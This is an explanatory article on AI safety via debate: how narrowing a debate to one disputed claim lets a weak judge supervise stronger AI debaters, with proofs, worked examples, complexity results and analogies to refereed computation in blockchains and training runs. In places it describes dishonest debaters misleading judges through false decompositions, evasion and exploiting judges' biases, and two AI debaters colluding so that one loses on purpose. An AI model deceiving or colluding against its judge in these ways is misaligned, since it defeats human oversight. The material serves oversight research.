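# Narrowing an AI Safety Debate to One Disputed Claim

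## What does it mean to narrow an AI debate to one disputed claim?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge, normally a person, who knows less about the subject than they do. The judge picks a winner, and developers use the verdicts to train the systems. Some versions narrow the debate to one disputed claim, a procedure researchers usually call recursion or zooming in. The debaters break an argument into smaller claims, pick one they disagree about, and repeat this with that claim until a single small claim remains. The judge's ruling on that claim settles the whole debate.

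### Judging work that the judge could not have done

Training an AI system requires some way of telling good output from bad. For simple tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For others, a person can only recognise success. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip joint by joint, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor reliably judge, because the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may have a flaw that somebody must then point out, and so on, which leads to a debate.

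*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the current example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent has to make many small decisions that each have several plausible options. It also has to follow rules that aren't in its instructions, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing whichever looks most surprising. Even an expert would find the finished work very hard to judge directly. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues raise the general worry that once AI systems match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, human feedback may no longer be usable for steering them.

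The 2018 proposal sets up debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Irving and his co-authors base the method on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they add that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a given setting.

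Irving and colleagues use a choice of holiday as their running example. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Neither discusses the beaches, temperatures or time of year. The debate follows one line of argument, and a debater who drops that line to propose Hawaii loses. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where the best first move depends on an enormous number of possible games, yet one game between two strong players is some evidence about which first move was best.

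### Claims, subclaims and the argument tree

The holiday debate narrows mostly by luck, as each speaker answers the last remark. To narrow an argument deliberately, debaters need to lay out its parts.

One debater, the defender, makes a claim, and the other, the challenger, disputes it. The defender supports the claim with several smaller claims, called subclaims, and asserts, often implicitly, that they would establish the larger claim if they were true. This assertion is called the inference step. In the simplest case, the defender infers that the claim is true because all the subclaims are true. Li and his co-authors also allow looser inference steps. For example, a claim might count as established if most of the published papers on a question support it, with each subclaim about one paper. In their model, both sides accept the rule for combining subclaims before the debate begins. If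 a debate's rules allow the inference step to be disputed, the challenger can attack either a subclaim or the step itself.

Each subclaim can have subclaims of its own, forming an argument tree with the original claim at the top. A branch is one subclaim together with everything that supports it. A leaf is a claim at the bottom that nobody divides further and that the judge must decide directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures such a tree by its width (q), the number of subclaims under each claim, and its depth (d), the number of successive divisions. A tree of width 3 and depth 4 has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 leaves, and in general a tree has q^d leaves. The method saves work because the debaters write out only the part of the tree they pass through, and the judge decides only one leaf.

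Elizabeth Barnes, who led debate experiments at OpenAI with Paul Christiano and others, described the idea on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. She said one debater has the tree in its head, and the other goes down it looking for a leaf with a flaw. If a capable opponent searches and ends at a sound leaf, the judge has some reason to trust the leaves that nobody inspected. She also distinguished the argument tree from the game tree, which contains every reply that either debater could make at every turn. In the holiday debate, "Bali is too hot" is in the game tree because a debater could say it, but it is in the argument tree for Alaska only if the case for Alaska rests on it.

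### One round of a narrowing debate

In *Writeup*, their account of work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues set out rules that people could play by. A round runs as follows.

1. Both debaters argue at the same time. Each supports their position with two to four subclaims, and the position and its support together may not exceed 250 characters.
2. Both debaters object. An objection may attack a particular subclaim or the overall structure of the argument, which means its inference step.
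3. Each debater concedes or contests the objections they have received. A conceded objection becomes part of the debater's own argument. A debater who contests an objection is staking the debate on its being wrong.
4. One contested objection goes forward, and the others drop out.
5. A new round starts, in which one debater defends the claim and the other defends the objection to it.

The rounds continue until they reach a preset limit or no contested objection remains. The judge then decides whether the last claim is better with the objection attached or without it, using the earlier rounds to understand what the claim means. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate, including the original question, however well the loser argued earlier.

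Judging a whole debate by one disputed claim is a severe rule, and it depends on assumptions about the debaters. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. The judge can then accept anything both debaters agree on, and only needs to find out which of them is wrong about the point still in dispute. They concede that nothing guarantees this assumption in practice, but argue that training only needs to make honesty the winning strategy, so it matters little how the judge would rule between two liars. The disputed point must also bear on the claim it was offered to support, because winning an argument over a harmless slip shows nothing about the original question.

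### From nine primes to two

In a small worked example from the same write-up, the dishonest debater claims there are 9 prime numbers up to 20. There are 8: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The debate goes through three disputes.

| Round | Dishonest debater's claim | Honest debater's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 |
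| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 |

If the total is wrong, the count for at least one part of the range must also be wrong. Four primes lie between 11 and 20, so a total of nine requires five up to 10. Three primes (2, 3 and 5) lie in the range up to 5, so five up to 10 requires two between 6 and 10. At each stage, the dishonest debater can give the true count for one part of the range only by adding the extra prime to the count for the other part, which the honest debater then disputes.

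By the last round, the judge has five numbers to check, 6 through 10, and only 7 is prime. The judge does not need to know how many primes there are up to 20, or to check the part of the range where the debaters agree.

The false claim would be true if "between" included 5, because the range would then contain two primes, 5 and 7. So the honest debater asks what the word means before objecting. In the example, the dishonest debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, which makes the claim false. Including 5 would have made the claim true but the inference step invalid, because 5 would be counted twice, once in each half of the range. The honest debater would then have contested the addition instead.

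Irving and his co-authors described a larger version in 2018. Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number and how many there are up to half of it, which together give a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which one. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge checks the arithmetic at each step and tests that last number.

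### A dispute about code

Counting is unusually easy to divide into parts. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors describe a case closer to the work people now give AI systems. One debater has written a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program) that is too large and complex to check quickly. The other debater reviews it and claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function step by step on that input to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library (a package of ready-made code), claiming that the library does not behave as the author says. The author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

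The judge can look up the version. Doing so takes no understanding of the pull request, and hardly any of the function.

The example is an illustration, not an experiment, and the link between the disputed claim and the answer is looser than in the primes example. A different version number does not prove that the function returns the wrong value, since the two versions may behave alike on that input. The author could contest the link, and the debate would need another round. A win for the author would show that the reviewer's chosen objection failed, not that the rest of the code is correct. Even that result is informative only if the reviewer chose well. Barnes made the same point to Filan about debates in general, saying that a win is evidence for an answer only if the losing side was raising the relevant criticisms. Developers would therefore train both debaters over many debates, so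 that a reviewer who overlooks the serious bug loses often enough to learn to look for it.

### Weighing two whole cases

In a free-form debate, nobody has to settle on one point. The debaters take turns saying what they like, and the judge reads the transcript and decides who made the better case overall. This format can be somewhat useful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges did better after hearing two models argue for opposite answers than after hearing one model that was told to defend the wrong answer half the time.

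Barnes and her colleagues first tried free-form debates, then gave them up. Their debaters argued about physics puzzles in statements of up to 350 characters, and the results were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate. The honest debater was supposed to be able to direct attention to the flaw, but the dishonest debater ignored the question, claimed not to understand it, or asked a different one, and the judge lost track of which objections had been answered. In many debates, both people repeated the best parts of their cases in slightly different words.

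A judge who weighs two whole cases in an unfamiliar subject must decide how much each argument counts, which requires something close to the expertise the judge lacks. If the debate is narrowed to one small claim, the judge needs to understand only that claim and enough context to interpret it. Barnes and her co-authors thought this was more likely to work in fields the judge does not understand, though they had not measured it. They also noticed a kind of dishonest argument that complicates this reasoning, in which a debater divides the problem in a misleading way and then makes only true statements within that division. The honest debater then has to attack the inference from the subclaims to the conclusion, which a judge may find harder to assess than a plain fact.

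The method therefore works only if someone can locate the error. A challenger can know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing which branch of the argument to attack, and in some arguments neither debater can find the error.

A debate also needs a rule that lets the honest debater focus on an error once they have found it, and that makes the verdict depend on that part of the argument. Barnes and her co-authors call this a key requirement. Under such a rule, a dishonest debater has to avoid every statement that would look clearly false on close inspection, which makes a wrong answer much harder to defend.

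Last, the judge has to recognise the error when they see it. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the original proposal, warned that people might judge badly even after the debaters had reached the simplest disputed fact, either because they lack the ability or because they believe what they want to believe. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that there may be a threshold of judging ability. Above it, debate would correct judges' mistakes and help them judge questions they couldn't judge alone. Below it, a debater's best strategy would be to exploit the judge's biases, and training would produce systems that are good at exploiting them.

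## Why must a false conclusion rest on a false premise or a faulty inference?

If every subclaim in an argument is true, and together they establish the conclusion, then the conclusion is true. So an argument for a false conclusion must contain a false subclaim or a faulty inference. Narrowing depends on this because it means the challenger of a false claim always has something to attack in the next round.

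### The proof

Suppose a defender supports a claim with three subclaims, and the claim must be true if all three are true. If the claim is false, the subclaims can't all be true, so at least one of them is false. The same reasoning applies to any number of subclaims.

The same reasoning applies one level down. The defender supports the false subclaim with smaller claims that together guarantee it, so at least one of those is false too. This holds at every further division, so a tree of depth 4 has at least one four-step path of false claims from the conclusion to a leaf.

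Li and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the defender answers a set of smaller yes-or-no questions and a fixed rule combines those answers into an answer to the original question. The rule must give the correct answer whenever the smaller answers are all correct. The defender loses at once if the rule, applied to their answers, does not give the conclusion they are defending. Suppose the rule does give that conclusion, but the conclusion is wrong. Then the defender must have answered at least one smaller question wrongly, because the rule would have given the correct conclusion if all the smaller answers were correct.

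The proof shows that an error exists, but not where it is. *Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, gives an example from formal logic. A defender who wants to establish a false statement F picks another statement A and makes two subclaims, that A is true and that A implies F. "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false. So if A is false, the first subclaim is false, and if A is true, the second is. Exactly one of them is false, but a challenger who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues identify this as the weakness of the original form of debate.

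The converse does not hold, because an argument with a false premise can still reach a true conclusion. For example, "All birds can fly, and a sparrow is a bird, so a sparrow can fly" has a false premise and a true conclusion. A false subclaim therefore discredits the argument but doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Someone defending a true claim needs an argument that is true at every step, or an opponent can discredit it.

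A reader commenting on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on why debate might favour honesty, lists what this requires. Every correct answer must have an argument tree whose leaves the judge can verify. The judge must also be able to verify each larger answer in the tree, assuming the answers beneath it are correct, and must never accept a wrong larger answer when the answers beneath it are right. The judge doesn't have to be able to find the tree, because the debaters do that.

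### Where the proof can fail

The proof assumes that the inference step holds, words keep their meaning, and every claim is either true or false, but any of these assumptions can fail.

A conclusion drawn from true premises can still be false if the inference is faulty. For example, a dishonest debater might argue that a company spent less this year than last because its sales, research and administration departments each spent less. All three subclaims are true, but the company spent more overall because it opened a fourth department in the spring, which the debater left out.

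Many steps in everyday reasoning hold only until someone mentions another fact. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* imagines a debate about how to spend a spare $100. One AI system suggests a kitten. The other accepts that the person's apartment allows pets, but objects that the person may have to move soon and the next apartment may not allow them. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten. The systems are disputing how far the fact about the current apartment supports buying a kitten, and each new consideration changes the answer without showing that fact to be false.

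Logic textbooks have an old example of an argument that shifts the meaning of a word: a feather is light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark. Each premise is true in one sense of "light", but no single sense makes both true. If a challenger attacks either premise, the defender can reply that they meant the other sense, which is why Barnes and her colleagues added cross-examination.

The third assumption, that every claim that isn't true is false, fails for a sentence like "The King of France is bald", which is Barnes and Christiano's example. France has no king, so the sentence isn't true, but calling it false suggests that France has a king with hair. The proof shows only that the subclaims are not all true. The challenger needs the third assumption to conclude that one of them is *false*.

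Vague claims cause similar trouble, since a debater who says that a treatment "helps" has said almost nothing that could be false. The debate system in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) therefore requires every claim to come with a prediction. Anyone who claims that a treatment reduces symptoms must say in advance how much improvement would confirm the claim and what result would refute it.

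A sceptic may doubt that real disputes have this form. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, a blog post about projects to improve online argument, says that people can almost never map a debate into premises and conclusions. The blogger had watched about a dozen such projects fail.

AI debaters are in a somewhat different position, because the rules require them to build an argument tree even if they didn't reach their answer that way. Barnes and Christiano accept that even an honest debater may have to give an argument that differs from their actual reasoning. But they think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something even when they couldn't write out, in any reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The proof is still valid in those cases, but it can't be applied because there is no argument tree.

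### When a false subclaim changes nothing

Some conclusions depend on every subclaim, as a mathematical proof depends on every line. Others need only most of their subclaims, so a challenger can find a real error that doesn't change the conclusion.

Li and his co-authors give the example of a claim that stands if most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the defender says that 66 are correct and support the claim. A majority is 50, so the claim would survive if the challenger discredited 16 of the 66, but it would fail if the challenger discredited 17. If the defender says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, discrediting just one would defeat it. Li and his co-authors measure this difference as the argument's sensitivity.

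Showing that one of the 66 papers is wrong should therefore not settle the original question unless the challenger also shows that the conclusion fails without that paper. The 2019 rules of Barnes and colleagues allow this because they let a defender concede objections, so the defender can give up a few of the 66 papers and continue the debate. The challenger then has to argue that the remaining papers are too few to support the conclusion, which is an objection to the inference.

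The protocol from Li et al. is stricter. The defender marks every paper yes or no, and loses if the debate ends on a paper they marked wrongly, even if correcting it would leave the majority intact. A defender who is right about the conclusion can therefore lose by marking one bad paper yes to pad the list. The penalty is for the false answer, and an honest defender avoids it by marking that paper no. But a loss is weaker evidence against the conclusion than it looks, unless the defender is good enough to mark every paper correctly.

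### Disputing the inference

The dishonest debater in the company example makes three true subclaims. If the rules force the challenger to pick one of them, the challenger loses. Barnes and Christiano list this among the problems they encountered.

The 2019 rules allowed an objection to an argument's structure. The later rules instead add a question to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" In the company example, the round would look like this.

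| Question | Dishonest debater | Honest debater |
|---|---|---|
| Did sales spend less? | Yes | Yes |
| Did research spend less? | Yes | Yes |
| Did administration spend less? | Yes | Yes |
| Given these answers, is it better to say that the company spent less or that it spent more? | Less | More |

The debaters disagree only about the last row, so the next round is about that row. The honest debater says a fourth department spent more than the other three saved. The dishonest debater can deny that the department exists or dispute its spending. Either way, they now disagree about something the judge can look up in the accounts.

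The added question also repairs the proof, which originally had to assume that the three subclaims guarantee the conclusion. That assumption is now a fourth claim, which a challenger can dispute like any other. If all four claims are true, the conclusion is true, so if the conclusion is false, at least one of the four is false.

Attacking an inference may still be the harder job. In the OpenAI debates, honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only criticise a misleading argument than when they made their own case. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, raised a related worry based on the known imbalance between attack and defence in competitive debating. These worries led to the symmetrical rounds in the 2019 rules.

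It helps if the defender has to write out the inference. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, every claim comes with an ordered chain of at least three reasoning steps from its support to its conclusion, and opponents commonly attack the weak steps. The system checks that the chain is present and in order, but a step can still be wrong, so someone has to read the chain.

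### Comparing answers instead of judging truth

The added question asks which answer is *better*, as does every other question in the later OpenAI rules. Both debaters give subquestions with answers, and each may propose a different answer to the other's subquestions. Barnes told Filan that the judge sees a question with two competing answers, along with the subquestions and supporting answers, and picks the better answer.

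Comparing answers avoids having to decide whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false. If one debater says he isn't bald and the other says that France has no king, the second answer is plainly better. Barnes and Christiano therefore redefine a flawed argument as one in which some answer doesn't follow from the answers beneath it or is obviously worse than the honest alternative. However, judging which answer is better establishes less than judging whether an answer is true, since the better of two answers can still be wrong.

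Comparing answers also lets debaters say how sure they are, but this requires a different scoring rule. Suppose the honest debater estimates that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore propose a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, and they train debaters to maximise their expected score instead of their chance of winning. Under a logarithmic rule, for example, the honest debater falls behind by about 0.02 points when the claim is true and gains about 5.3 points when it is false. Over 100 such claims, the honest debater finishes roughly 8.6 points ahead.

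Probabilities cause another difficulty when subclaims depend on each other. Suppose someone has left a key in one of two drawers, and a dishonest debater argues that it is in neither. The subclaims are that the key isn't in the left drawer and that it isn't in the right one. The honest debater knows that one of these is false but not which, so the honest probability for each is 50%. Multiplying these probabilities as if the subclaims were independent gives a 25% chance that both are true, when the real chance is zero.

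Barnes and Christiano solve this by making each answer conditional on the defender's earlier answers. The honest debater gives 50% to "not in the left drawer", then 0% to "not in the right drawer, *given that it isn't in the left*". The chance that both are true is now 0.5 × 0 = 0, which is correct. The debaters also have a clear disagreement to pursue. The honest debater still doesn't know where the key is, but the judge only needs to decide whether it could be missing from the right drawer if it isn't in the left.

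### Can debaters dispute inferences for ever?

Turning the inference into another claim creates a new inference, that the old subclaims and the new claim together establish the conclusion. A challenger could dispute that inference too.

Lewis Carroll described this problem in 1895. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the Tortoise accept two premises from Euclid's geometry:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
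- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.

The conclusion (Z) is that the two sides are equal. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept another statement (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees and has him write C down. It still doesn't accept Z, because it has not yet granted that if A, B *and C* are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds that statement as D, and then needs E for the same reason. Months later he is still writing. The Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to go.

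Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, their introduction to a collection of essays on Carroll's dialogue, that more than 120 years of discussion have produced no accepted resolution and that many scholars doubt Carroll had a specific purpose in mind. For debate, it is enough to accept the modest lesson that Weatherson (2009) draws in *Rules, norms and basic knowledge*, that a rule of inference is different from a premise and nobody can treat every rule as a further premise. He adds that Carroll's argument is compatible with there being only one rule.

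A debate needs only a judge who will go from "these subclaims are true" and "if they are true, the conclusion is true" to the conclusion, without asking for a third statement to connect the two. Achilles is stuck because he has to persuade the Tortoise, whereas a defender has to persuade the judge, and a judge who finds C obvious will rule against a challenger who disputes it. The Tortoise's tactic would also fail under the later OpenAI rules, which require a challenger to offer a better answer. The Tortoise only withholds agreement and never says that C is false, or that the two sides have different lengths.

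The regress is more serious when the challenger always has something to say. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* starts from the hope that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad, including bad objections and bad replies to objections. The essay originally proposed a scoring system to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever, but after a discussion in the comments, its author conceded that scoring could not solve this. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell an honest debate from a dishonest one. The author instead assumed that such replies, even if they always exist, are harder to find during training than honest ones.

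A limit on the number of rounds will end any debate, but if the limit arrives during a dispute about an inference, the judge has to rule on that inference as it stands. The protocol of Li and his co-authors avoids this problem because nobody can dispute the agreed rule for combining answers once the debate starts. A debater who divides a claim in a way the rule doesn't allow loses immediately. This is safe only if a person can easily verify that correct smaller answers settle the larger question. The rule may therefore reject some divisions that are correct but hard to verify, and a defender whose only good argument needs one of those divisions cannot use it.

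## How much work does checking one path save the judge?

An argument tree with three subclaims under each claim and eight successive divisions has 3^8 = 6,561 leaves. In a debate that follows one path through the tree, the judge sees three subclaims in each of eight rounds, 24 claims in all, and rules on one leaf. A ninth division would triple the number of leaves to 19,683 but add only three claims to the path. In general, a tree with q subclaims under each claim and d divisions has q^d leaves, but one path shows the judge only about q × d claims. When supporters of debate describe an exponential saving, they mean that the number of leaves grows exponentially with depth while the judge's reading grows only linearly.

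Checking one path saves the judge little work when the argument is shallow. With a width of three and a depth of two, the tree has nine leaves and the path shows six claims, so a careful judge might as well check all nine leaves.

The shape of the tree also matters. Each of these trees has 6,561 leaves:

| Subclaims under each claim | Rounds | Claims the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 9 | 4 | 36 |
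| 81 | 2 | 162 |
| 6,561 | 1 | 6,561 |

Dividing each claim into three parts gives the judge the least to read, but dividing it into more parts takes fewer rounds. That can be worth the extra reading if each round is slow or expensive.

### Halving a long computation

Some arguments look more like chains than trees, because each step depends on the one before. Irving and colleagues point out that debaters can turn a chain into a shallow tree by repeatedly halving it, as they halved the range of numbers in the prime-counting debate.

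Suppose Alice and Bob agree on how a computation of 1,048,576 steps begins but disagree about its result. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, after step 524,288. If Bob agrees, their disagreement must arise in the second half. Otherwise, it arises in the first. Either way, they agree on how that half begins and disagree on how it ends, so they can halve it again in the same way.

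Since 1,048,576 is 2^20, one step remains after 20 rounds, and the judge carries it out. Doubling the length of the computation adds one round, so a computation of about a billion steps takes 30 rounds.

The procedure works only if the computation gives the same result every time. If some steps depend on chance, two honest debaters can report different midpoints even if neither made a mistake.

### What the PSPACE result proves

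Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Irving and his co-authors replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program and worked out which questions a debate could answer.

Without any debaters, the program can answer the questions in the class P, which are those a computer can solve in polynomial time. If one debater proposes a solution and the program checks it, the program can answer the questions in the class NP, which have solutions that are easy to check but may be hard to find. If a second debater may reply once, the program can answer questions of the form "does Alice have a statement that survives every reply Bob could make?"

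More turns let debate answer harder questions. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by both debaters gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns, and counting the primes up to an enormous number.

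The proof uses the textbook theorem that every yes-or-no question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a question about whether Alice can win a game whatever Bob does. Alice moves first, the two take turns, and she wins if the final position passes an easy test. The debate is that game, so Alice can be sure of winning it exactly when the answer to the original question is yes.

A computer with 100 bits of memory, including the bits that record its place in the program, has 2^100 possible states, or about 10^30. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat itself forever, so a computation that finishes takes at most 2^100 steps. In each round, Alice states the computer's 100-bit state at the midpoint of the disputed steps, and the debate continues on one half. After 100 rounds, a single step is left, and the judge has read about 10,000 bits.

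Alice, however, has to know what the memory contains halfway through a computation that may have 10^30 steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would take more than 30,000 years to finish it. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move. Irving and his co-authors call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, and they don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude only that the judge's limits need not limit the questions debate can answer. Later theorists have studied debaters with limited computing power, who may be unable to find the error.

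### Counting the bits a judge reads

Polynomial time can still be far too long for a person. If judging takes time proportional to the cube of the question's length, a million-character question takes a billion billion steps. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how little of a debate the judge needs to read.

Their method starts from a circuit, a computation written as simple logical operations called gates, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her list or points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then looks up that gate's output and its two inputs. In a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, identifying one gate takes 20 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 23 bits. Bob goes straight to the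 error without successive rounds of halving, but Alice has to write out more than a million values.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors then apply the method to judging itself. Alice writes out every step a polynomial-time judge would take to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The real judge checks only that step. They prove that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE this way, with the judge reading a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.

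The figure of about 20 bits for a million-bit input, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues give in their conclusion for problems of any complexity, is better read as a minimum. If the answer can depend on any part of the input, the judge must be able to look at any of a million places, which takes about 20 bits. Letting the judge look in random places and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers the minimum by at most three bits. The maximum depends on the complexity of the original judging procedure. For a procedure that would take a circuit of a trillion gates, it is about 43 bits. That is still very little, but the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would show the same logarithmic growth.

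A judge who reads so little of a large input has to trust the parts they are shown. In the 2018 proposal, debaters show the judge small pieces of a question too big to take in, such as one region of a 10-gigapixel photograph. Irving and his co-authors require that the debaters be unable to falsify these pieces. The judge also needs to see the relevant evidence. For example, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

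### Disputes over outsourced computation

Computer scientists have built systems that narrow disputes this way, in which a machine checks the last step. In refereed delegation, a client with a small computer sends the same job to several powerful servers. If the servers return the same answer, the client accepts it. If two of them disagree, they repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation until one step remains, which the client carries out itself.

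In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) showed that this gives the client the right answer as long as at least one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be honest. The number of rounds grows as the logarithm of the computation's length. *Refereed delegation of computation*, the same team's 2013 journal article, includes a prototype for the x86 processors in ordinary computers.

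A computer's memory can hold gigabytes of data at the midpoint of a job, too much to send to the client in every round. The servers instead send a hash, a short string computed from the data. Finding two different sets of data with the same hash is practically impossible, so matching hashes show that two servers agree. For the same reason, a server that has sent a hash can't later substitute different data.

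Blockchains are shared records kept by many computers whose owners don't trust one another, and some run programs as well as recording payments. In 2018, every computer maintaining Ethereum, the best-known blockchain of this kind, had to repeat every step of every program. In *Arbitrum*, Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018) proposed running the programs elsewhere and using the blockchain only to settle disputes.

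In their system, someone posts a claim about what a program did, along with a deposit. If nobody challenges the claim before a deadline, it takes effect. A challenger must also post a deposit. The claimant then divides the computation in half, the challenger picks the half to dispute, and they repeat this until one instruction remains. The claimant must then supply a short proof that the instruction does what the claimant said, and the blockchain checks it.

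On a 2013 laptop, one Arbitrum program calculated 970,000 hashes a second, compared with about 1,600 for all of Ethereum at the time. Programs can run this fast because the referee does almost nothing unless somebody objects. The test involved no dispute, so most of the gain did not come from narrowing, which keeps the referee's work small when there is a dispute.

### Deposits and deadlines

A party who is going to lose a dispute can still benefit from dragging it out. Kalodner and colleagues give each move a deadline, and a party who misses it loses. The loser forfeits a deposit, half to the winner and half to the referee. Someone can still block a program by challenging every claim about it, but each challenge costs them at least half a deposit and delays the program only for the length of one dispute. The deposit must be large enough to make repeated challenges too expensive.

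Under the 2018 rules, a challenged claim doesn't take effect even if the claimant wins, but the claimant may post it again. Without this rule, a cheat could post a false claim, have an accomplice challenge it and lose on purpose, and get the claim accepted. Two AI debaters could collude in the same way, and the win would look honest to a judge who checked only the last disputed step.

Accomplices could also cause long delays in the version of Arbitrum that went into service in 2020, which let each party take part in only one dispute at a time. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which one party backs a false claim and its accomplices back the true one. The attacker arranges for the false claimant to face all of its accomplices before it faces anyone honest, and each accomplice loses as slowly as the rules allow. Each dispute can last two challenge periods,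 or about two weeks, so an attacker with ten deposits could cause a delay of roughly 20 weeks. To prevent this, Arbitrum let only a selected group of parties take part.

Alvarez and his co-authors designed BoLD to replace that version. Each party must commit at the start to the whole history of the computation as well as its result. Anyone who has the correct history can then make the next move for the honest side, so an attacker can't hold up honest parties by making them wait their turn. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) dates BoLD's launch on Ethereum to 12 February 2025. It estimates that an honest party would have to post at most about 60 transactions in a dispute.

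Most of the time allowed for the sixty transactions is a margin against attack. Alvarez and colleagues describe a time limit that works like a chess clock, running only while a party has to move. An honest party would normally need several hours for all its moves in a two-party dispute, but an attacker might temporarily stop messages from reaching the blockchain, and a cautious estimate allows about a week for that. They also describe a way to save rounds by dividing the computation into more than two parts. Using 32 parts each time would reduce a million-step dispute from 20 rounds to 4.

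In its documentation, Arbitrum recommends large deposits of 3,600 ETH (Ethereum's currency) for posting claims, plus 555 and 79 ETH for disputes at the two finer levels of detail. The disputed computation can have up to 2^69 steps, or about 590 billion billion. The developers based the deposits partly on the cost of delay. In October 2024, Arbitrum held about $3.4 billion of its users' assets, and at 5% interest a year, one more week of waiting would cost those users about $3.3 million. A dispute that starts at the last moment can hold up withdrawals for up to 14 days. The developers also calculate that, even if transaction fees are very high, attackers would have to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders spend.

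Narrowing is cheap by comparison. *Fraud Proof Protocols*, a post on Arbitrum's research forum, estimates that following one path through a simplified version of BoLD, with 26 divisions and a final check, costs about 1.3 ETH in transaction fees.

### Finding one wrong operation in a training run

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning. Suppose a customer pays two companies to train the same neural network on the same data, and they return different networks. The referee first finds the training step at which the two runs diverge. Within that step, the referee finds the first operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, for which both companies had the same inputs but got different results. The referee then repeats only that operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the computation needed to run the network.

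The companies have more to do. During training, they save the state of the network at intervals. If there is a dispute, they rerun the disputed interval and save more states within it, then repeat this on smaller intervals until they reach a single step. With 20 saved states at each level, the reruns add up to 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 and so on, or just over 5% of the original training. With 100, they add up to about 1%, but the storage needed for a network of 8 billion parameters rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

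Getting both companies to produce exactly the same numbers takes more computation. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and different chips add in different orders. Two honest companies could therefore disagree, and the dispute would narrow to an operation that neither got wrong. To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of the additions. It increased the time needed to train a network of 1 billion parameters by 67% on a large chip and by 374% on a smaller one. Since two companies do the whole job, the total computation is about 3.3 times the normal amount on the large chip and 9.5 times on the smaller one. A cryptographic proof that a single company did the job correctly would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself.

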